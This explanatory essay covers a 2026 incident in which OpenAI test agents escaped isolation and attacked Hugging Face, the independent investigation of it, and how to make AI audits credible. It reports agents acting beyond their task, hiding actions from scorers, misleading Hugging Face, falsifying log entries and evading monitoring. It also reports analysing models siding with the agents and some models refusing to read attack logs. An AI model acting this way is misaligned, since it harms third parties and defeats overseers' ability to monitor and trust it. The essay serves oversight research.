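In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code. Hugging Face noticed first, cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't recognise the intruders as its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the break-in.

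*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. It was written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own findings.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

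On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual account activity connected with ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff who followed up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the same account at the outside company, along with the address of an OpenAI server.

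OpenAI and Hugging Face had no shared identifier like the routing numbers in US share trading, so they matched their evidence using stolen credentials that happened to appear in both companies' records. OpenAI's dates give a delay of nine days, one fewer than Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings, which it describes in the technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

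| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Security software raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alarm followed an outage, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July |
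| 19 July | Security software flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection the next day |

The monitoring software raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and responders correctly identified the source but failed in deciding how to respond. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its most severe alerts about agents' behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this would probably have stopped the test if it had been applied to the June alarm.

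OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is somewhat stronger.

### Seven questions and six days

The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues was an audit after an incident. Outsiders examined records from a fixed period, working from seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI proposed the last question, and the others resembled ones METR had already published.

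| Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public release (about 5%) |
| What were their instructions? | To solve a hacking exercise by one specified method. Other agents later sent them requests |
| What happened, and in what order? | Agents began cooperating on 8 July and attacked from 11 July. Activity fell sharply by 13 July |
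| What was the agents' reasoning? | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the group find ways to cheat |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mostly from the automated scorer they expected. A few misled Hugging Face |
| Did agents collaborate? | Yes, on projects that involved dozens or hundreds of them |
| Did ExploitGym contribute? | Yes. Many exercises were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

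Answering the questions about reasoning and collaboration required evidence about the group, because one agent's record might show only that it received a request and carried it out. The investigators could follow chains of delegation by matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point worked on assignments that went back to a single coordinating agent. The investigators also searched every record for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

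OpenAI at first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. The team used about $400,000 of these credits to run the AI models that helped analyse the records.

OpenAI could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators kept the right to say whether the redactions mattered, and they state that, apart from the gaps they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers can't check it against the missing text. The investigators also acknowledge that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they considered whether a harsh report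 might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues could not use the internal research model that had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So, unlike the lender with its approving agent, Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the model under changed conditions, for example to see whether the agents would still have attacked if their exercises had been solvable.

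### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

An auditor who depends on the audited company for records needs a way to find out what is missing. Accountants often sample delivery notes from the warehouse and look for the matching entries in the sales ledger. A note with no entry means the ledger is incomplete. Wijk and colleagues did much the same with two sets of records from OpenAI. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of about 6,000 files, and the rest included about 63,000 messages. The other set consisted of transcripts, each containing one agent's trace and written reasoning.

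At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. During their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack. They traced only 3 of the 15 to an author in the transcripts, and OpenAI traced 6 after a more thorough search. Even this small sample was enough to show that the transcripts missed much of the attack. If they had covered 90% of the messages about it, the chance of tracing six or fewer would have been about one in 350,000. OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

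For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With the earlier ones, and allowing for overlap, this made about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that sent the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, or probably did, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

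(A more detailed breakdown in their appendix adds up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice. The difference is too small to matter.)

Let *q* be the share of all messages whose authors are missing from the transcripts. The chance that a random sample of 100 includes at most one such message is:

(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*q*(1 − *q*)⁹⁹

If 5% of messages had authors missing from the transcripts, the chance of a result this good would be 3.7%. If 4.7% did, the chance would be 5%, the usual cut-off. The sample is therefore good evidence that more than 95% of messages have authors in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues write "well over 95%", which is a reasonable best guess but a little stronger than the sample alone can support.

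Many of the agents' transcripts had gaps and some ended too early, so finding a transcript doesn't guarantee that it is complete. The investigators found the exact action for 93 messages, so the true share of recorded actions is probably between 86% and 97%. Their own estimate is "a bit over 90%".

Even an excellent result leaves room for important omissions, since 1% of 63,000 messages is 630. If only ten messages held evidence of a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff, a sample of 100 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them. The sample also favours agents that wrote more. Each draw was 500 times as likely to pick an agent that wrote 500 messages as one that wrote a single message, and an agent that read the board and joined the attack without writing anything could not be picked. The sample also excluded files and messages that agents sent elsewhere, although scans of the transcripts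 suggested that such messages were a small minority.

The test also compares two sets of records from the same company, so it would not detect a message that was missing along with its author's transcript. To reduce this risk, the investigators also searched the transcripts for agents that had deleted messages from the board. They found attempts, but none that had succeeded. An OpenAI researcher also helped them examine 18.8 million entries left out of their copy, and these did not look like deliberate messages.

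The larger set of transcripts changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. Until the third visit, they had mistaken one agent's name for the title of a project and had not discovered that agents had falsified some of the records.

### False entries and missing times

At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed some falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues knew about. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They couldn't rule out better-hidden cases, but argue that if there were any, they would have expected to find some that were only moderately well hidden.

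Attestation might not have helped, because a system can sign a false entry as easily as a true one.

OpenAI's report also describes agents tampering with records, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Both could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts. An auditor would need to know whether they are, because an operator can't rely on a monitor whose logs contain false entries.

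The transcripts also lacked the time of each action, so the investigators estimated times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. If it saw 10:00 and later 10:10, with nine actions in between, they dated the fifth to 10:05. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. A transcript already gives the order of one agent's actions, so these errors matter mainly for comparisons between agents. They make it risky to claim, for instance, that one agent acted seconds after another told it to.

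### An investigation carried out largely by AI

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read). A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take three people working full time about 11 years. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

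These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the team could check properly. The figure of 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysing agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

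GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and a model that examines copies of itself may share their blind spots. Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have detected a lie. Reading the agents' messages to one another might even have made it more inclined to side with the agents. The team's manual checks and message tracing give some protection against ordinary errors, but GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the tracing too.

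Having a second model repeat part of the analysis would have been a sensible check. Hugging Face used a different model for its own investigation, though not by design. According to Tom's Hardware, it first tried two Anthropic models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The METR and Redwood team ran into similar blocks until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the blocks removed. Investigators who need a commercial model to read evidence of an attack may therefore need its developer's permission, which creates a conflict of interest if they are investigating that developer.

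### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on its servers but not what they were trying to achieve. In its forensic analysis, the company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 16 July, it first reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, and a fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into negative findings in such accounts. Even if investigators see no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, data may have left by a route those logs didn't cover.

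The accounts differ on the agents' motive. The Decoder's summary of the forensic analysis says the agents were trying to steal solutions to the exercises, and OpenAI's technical report likewise describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents spent most of their effort learning how the scorer worked. Many agents already had the answer to their exercise but believed the scorer would reject it unless they had found it by the approved method. OpenAI's shorter account also describes this, and adds that the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The difference in motive affects the remedy, because locking away the solutions would not have stopped an agent that already had one.

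OpenAI had data that the outsiders lacked on which exercises its models had solved. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is strong evidence that apparently impossible tasks contributed to the agents' behaviour, although it doesn't show that they were the only cause.

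OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training, and reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings and that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run. These claims are more believable because they reflect badly on OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine them.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This reassurance also calls for caution, because OpenAI studied the incident with monitors that it had improved using hindsight. If the current system benefited from the same work, recognising this attack was an easy test. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate either, so nobody can tell whether staff would have acted on the alert.

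### What the investigators could not ask

Their agreement with OpenAI excluded:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
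- the use of message boards during training from May, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July

The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate some of its findings on the breach, but OpenAI had brought it in to assist its lawyers.

On 28 July, the day before it settled these terms, METR published a much more ambitious proposal for AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones for root causes. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them in depth. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, so the proposal addressed a recurring problem.

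| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps |
| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Retrain models without certain data, to see whether the behaviour disappears | Out of scope |
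| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face inquiry did this well, publishing a report less than six weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its role. It was far better at establishing what the agents did than why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

### Powers like those of accident investigators

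Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the inquiry. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the inquiry's limits "terrifying" and pointed to warnings OpenAI had missed. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that the team was too small and asked why nobody was investigating the agents' attack on OpenAI itself. The commenter slightly overstated the restriction on dates. The agreed period began on 26 June, although almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later.

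*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* makes a different objection, that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents attacked an outside company. This seems largely right, since OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May and the public disclosures came after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that in the same week OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions and the company promised a technical report without giving a date.

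Aviation investigators don't need an invitation. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony, decide what to examine, and publish its conclusions without the manufacturer's approval. Manufacturers supply engineers to help with the technical work, but the board determines the probable cause. After the Überlingen collision, German investigators examined air traffic control and the international rules as well as the two aircraft. If the airlines had been able to limit the inquiry to the cockpits, the report would have left out some of its most useful lessons.

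With similar powers, investigators could have started with OpenAI's response to the June alarm, examined the training data and insisted on controlled access to the main model. They would also have had less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations. But companies facing compulsory investigations might write less down or share only what the law requires. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood team more data than it had first planned to, and a hostile company might have kept to the original two days. US law reduces this problem in aviation by keeping the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that engineers can speak more freely about the causes of a crash.

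Legal powers would not have supplied the missing times or corrected the false entries. Airliners have to carry crash-protected flight recorders, so a usable record usually exists before an investigation begins. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require operators to log the time of every action and keep the logs where agents can't alter them. It would also have to require operators to preserve the models involved in an incident, because a transcript can't show what an agent would have done under different conditions.

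### Outside assessments since August

METR and Redwood also ran a pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, to test what evaluators could learn by working inside the company. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

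The pilot examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's claims about the newer system. It shows that outsiders with access to the code can find faults that a review of past transcripts might miss. However, the public learned less from the pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood published only a broad summary, and this time they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

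In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. In November, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including training data, source code and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires. METR will examine alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest training run that rewards models for completing tasks. Access to training data would be a substantial improvement on the August inquiry.

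Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found important restrictions in the terms. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons, and selects which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than one METR had proposed in October. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these restrictions come from the announcements themselves.)

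As ITPro describes them, the November assessments cover OpenAI's models and safeguards more generally and don't re-examine the July attack on Hugging Face. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI the same month might lead to a new examination of it. The state's attorney general cited the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, including those on the May and June warnings that the METR and Redwood team had agreed not to investigate.

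## What makes an audit credible

Suppose the invoice company wants an auditor to confirm that its agents pay only genuine, approved invoices. A clean report is worth something only if the auditor would have found and reported a problem. Accountants' professional codes try to ensure this by requiring auditors to be independent, with no ties to the client that could influence the result. Under these codes, an auditor is either independent or not.

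Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too crude when companies use AI agents both to do the work and to audit it. An auditor with no stake in the company might use the same language model as the approving agent, and be fooled by the same fake invoices. It might also rely on logs that the company could have edited. They propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

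| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions and tools | The agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or the model's provider |
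| 2 | An outside firm that the company chooses and pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates a record before logging it |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Someone who breaks the secure hardware |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor uses the company's own model (0) and relies on the agent's account of itself (0), the audit gets a 0 overall, though the average would be 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade because a company seeking an undeserved clean report has to defeat only one of the protections. It can bribe an auditor who has good evidence, or forge evidence well enough to convince an honest one.

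The rule is about favourable reports, so an audit with a low grade can still be useful. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's logs and used a model that took part in the Hugging Face attack for much of the analysis, so their inquiry would get a 1 at best. That weakens the report's reassuring findings much more than the ones that embarrassed OpenAI, which had no motive to forge evidence against itself.

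A more serious difficulty is that a 1 for control may not be as bad as a 1 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the three scales have no common unit, and that splitting one level in two could change the grade of an otherwise identical audit. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades along with the lowest.

### Faults that both the agent and the auditor miss

Suppose the approving agent misses 20% of fake invoices, and an auditing agent that checks the same invoices also misses 20%. How many get past both depends on the correlation *ρ* between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two agents always miss the same invoices. With miss rates of *p*ᴀ and *p*ʙ, the definition of correlation is:

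*ρ* = ( Pr(both miss) − *p*ᴀ*p*ʙ ) / √( *p*ᴀ(1 − *p*ᴀ) *p*ʙ(1 − *p*ʙ) )

Rearranging this gives:

Pr(both miss) = *p*ᴀ*p*ʙ + *ρ* √( *p*ᴀ(1 − *p*ᴀ) *p*ʙ(1 − *p*ʙ) )

When both miss rates are 0.2, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16:

| Correlation | Fakes that both miss | Share of the approving agent's misses that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
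| 1 | 20% | None |

As with the lender's three agents, only testing both together would show which row applies.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. The average verdict of *n* auditors, each pair with correlation *ρ*, has a variance of:

( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ) × ( 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* )

For independent auditors, the second bracket is 1. So *n* correlated auditors give an average as reliable as that of this many independent ones:

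*n* / ( 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* )

Nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent ones. Even a thousand would count as slightly less than two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were together worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were rating generated text, so this correlation may not apply to audits. The result still suggests that using an auditor model from a different vendor reduces shared mistakes but does not come close to eliminating them.

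Human programmers also make correlated errors. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, presumably because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

The correlation between pairs of auditors also doesn't determine how often a large panel misses a fault. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44. If some faults are undetectable to every auditor, all nine members of a panel could miss as many as 4.6%. If faults vary smoothly in how hard they are to detect, all nine might miss only 0.9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, and they now treat the higher figure as an upper limit. Researchers would need to test at least three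 auditors together to start telling the two cases apart.

An ordinary program that compares each invoice with the purchase order and delivery note has none of a language model's blind spots. It will find every duplicate invoice if its rules define what counts as a duplicate, but it won't find a kind of fraud that nobody thought of. It can also repeat a mistake from the specification if the same person configured both the program and the agent.

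An auditing agent can also lose its independence if the approving agent can send it a persuasive explanation, because the auditor may then change its verdict without new evidence. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* argues that independence is therefore a property of the system around a model rather than of the model itself, and recommends strict rules on what an auditing model sees and when it may change its verdict.

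### Where the 5.9% figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a fairly conventional internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The audit would use a human team, a second agent from the same model family as the first, and the provider's logs. The figure comes from a formula, and nobody carried out the audit.

Of 1,000 faults, the audited agent misses 100. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the auditing agent shares the weaknesses behind 90 of these misses, so it misses the same 90 faults. It catches nearly all of the other ten. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults the auditing agent catches, so about six of the 100 are reported.

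The paper applies the same formula to other arrangements and to four types of fault. These include an instruction hidden in a supplier's note that makes the agent drop a warning, and an operator rewriting the log afterwards.

| Audit | Grades for control, sharing and evidence | Hidden instruction | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% |
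| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, unrelated models and a fixed program, attested logs | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% |
| Outside firm, unrelated models and a fixed program, attested logs | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated models and a fixed program, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 0% |

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If the share of common misses is between 80% and 95%, and the internal team reports between 40% and 80% of what the agent catches, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% under a less generous assumption about the unrelated models.

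The zeros don't depend on these numbers, because even a perfect auditor who reads only the log will find nothing if the operator can rewrite it undetectably. The large gap between the first and fourth audits also held under every alternative Ghanem and Al-Bander tried, as did their finding that averaging the three grades usually makes an audit look better than it is.

The first audit may be better than the model implies, because the model doesn't count anything the human team finds by itself. An experienced bookkeeper who phones a few suppliers might catch fakes that fool both agents. The model also doesn't count false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would get a perfect score.

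Studies have measured how well AI auditors perform, but they don't test this model. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several language models on transcripts of agents' work that human reviewers had already labelled. With false alarms limited to 5% of normal runs, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent deliberately hid its abilities. Researchers had produced the cases of hidden abilities by instructing models to perform badly and then deleting those instructions from the models' written reasoning, so real cases may look different. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the labelling.

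Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. Suppose an auditor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 800 of 10,000 runs. If *x* is the true share of bad runs, then:

0.08 = 0.8*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*)

This gives *x* = 4%, or 400 bad runs. The auditor caught 320 of them and missed 80, and the other 480 flags are false alarms. The 4% estimate is useful to a regulator even though most of the flags are wrong, provided the two error rates are still accurate for the new runs.

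To follow up individual cases, people would have to review all 800 flags. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) use an economic model in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* to argue that a partial investment in AI monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterring violations, and that false alarms matter as much as the catch rate when human reviewers are scarce.

### Who pays the auditor

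In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an outside firm reports 90% of what it catches even though the company it audits pays it. The best evidence on whether firms paid this way report what they find comes from factories in Gujarat, India, and it is much less favourable.

Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who depended on it for future business. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and published the results in 2013. They took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to the new system, which had four changes:

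- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot, when the true share was 59%. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was in fact too high. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so hiring better people doesn't fully explain the improvement. The factories then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

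All the factories in the new system got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much, since an auditor who expects someone to check a reading has a reason to report it correctly. In AI audits, a second team could redo a random sample of the first auditor's tests. This is harder than repeating a measurement at a chimney because a company may have deleted the model that was tested, so the second team would need preserved models and logs.

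Under the old system, auditors reported at most 7 of every 59 violations, or about 12%. If an outside firm in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model reported only 12% of what it caught, the 77.3% in their table would fall to about 10%, well below the internal team's 51.6%. AI auditors may well be more honest than pollution auditors in a market that had become largely corrupt. But nobody has measured reporting rates for AI, and the model's conclusion that a company gains more by changing the auditor's technology than by changing who controls the auditor depends on those rates.

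In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects competition to make AI auditors lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess packages of loans, and could go to another agency if the first refused the top rating. The agencies had government certification, as AI auditors would under the proposals Scholl criticises. Penalties for bad work may also be too small to matter. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

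Assigning auditors at random would prevent companies from choosing a lenient one. It would also make it harder for them to choose a specialist, and specialist skill matters more in auditing AI than in measuring dust in a chimney. A public body could assign auditors at random from a list of those with the right skills, if the list were long enough.

### Attestation and incomplete records

The score on the evidence scale depends on how the operator keeps its logs. A chain of hashes makes changes to old entries visible, but an operator that controls the whole log could change an entry and rebuild the chain. If the operator also regularly sends the latest hash to an outside witness, a rebuilt chain will not match the witness's records, and the logs qualify for a score of 2.

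It doesn't stop a provider from fabricating an entry before adding it to the chain. Attested execution addresses this problem with special hardware:

1. The agent's software runs in a sealed area of a processor, which the owner of the computer can't read or change.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the code and settings it has loaded, and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The auditor compares this hash with the hash of the version it has examined.
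4. The software signs each log entry with a second key, which the processor's signed statement ties to that code.

A valid entry must then have come from the software the auditor examined, unless someone has broken the hardware's security. But attestation doesn't show that the software acted correctly. If a sealed payment agent acts on a forged email, it will produce an authentic record of a payment to a criminal. Ghanem and Al-Bander also mention a package of safety rules, only some of which loaded, with no warning. Checking the package alone wouldn't have revealed this.

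Attestation also does not show that a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that hashed pages at 3,413 web addresses to detect later changes. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of half a page can be correct, signed and attested, but it can't be used to detect changes in the other half. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why.

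The invoice company has the same gap if a clerk can pay through the bank's website, because those payments never enter the attested log. A random sample from the log wouldn't reveal them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how to draw a sample that neither the company nor the auditor can bias, and says that finding items missing from the list requires outside evidence. The auditor could get a statement directly from the bank and look for payments with no log entry.

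### Random audits when violators can hide the evidence

As with fines for collusion, rare audits can deter violations if the penalty is large enough. If a violator gains *G* when nobody notices and loses *R* when caught, the chance of being caught, *p*, must satisfy:

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *R*)

To deter a violation, the penalty must be at least 9 times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, and at least 19 times if it is 5%. *Verifiable Random Sampling* adds that a company is much harder to deter if it can repeat an audit in secret and show only the best result. If it runs five independent audits, each with a 10% chance of detecting the violation, it gets caught only if all five detect it. The chance of that is one in 100,000, so the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

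This calculation treats the chance of detection as fixed. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models a violator that can reduce it. A provider, such as OpenAI, writes the agent's objective, including the penalties, and commits to a random method of choosing which runs to audit. The agent then chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for instance by rewriting its command history.

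In an example with invented numbers, an audit finds 90% of the violations that agents don't try to hide. An agent that hides a violation loses 10 points by doing so and lowers the detection rate to 20%. An agent that is caught loses 100 points. Of 100 agents, 80 would gain 20 points from a violation and the other 20 would gain 12 points.

| | Audits of 10% of runs | Audits of 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
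| Average cost of an open violation | 9 | 27 |
| Average cost of a hidden violation | 12 | 16 |
| Agents that still violate | 100, all openly | 80, all hiding it |
| Chance of catching each violator | 9% | 6% |
| Violators caught, on average | 9 | About 5 |

Tripling the number of audits deters 20 agents and makes the other 80 hide their violations. The number caught falls by almost half, while violations fall by only a fifth. A manager who tracked only the number caught would greatly overestimate the improvement. If fewer agents had stopped, the number caught could have fallen while violations hardly changed. Gans and Holden also point out that hiding a violation can cause further harm to outsiders, so the remaining violations may become worse.

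They find that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions: the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't predict which runs the provider will audit, and the provider can increase the penalty as much as necessary. The example satisfies the first condition, since an audit still finds 20% of hidden violations. If the provider audits only 5% of runs, a penalty above 1,000 points would make the agent lose more than 20 points on average for even a hidden violation. Such a penalty might be impossible to impose on a person, who has limited wealth and could refuse the job, but an AI agent's provider can write it into the training objective.

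If the agent could erase all the evidence by giving up 10 points, it would still gain 10 points from a violation worth 20, no matter how large the penalty was or how often the provider ran audits. The provider would have to make the agent lose more points for hiding evidence or make the violation less rewarding.

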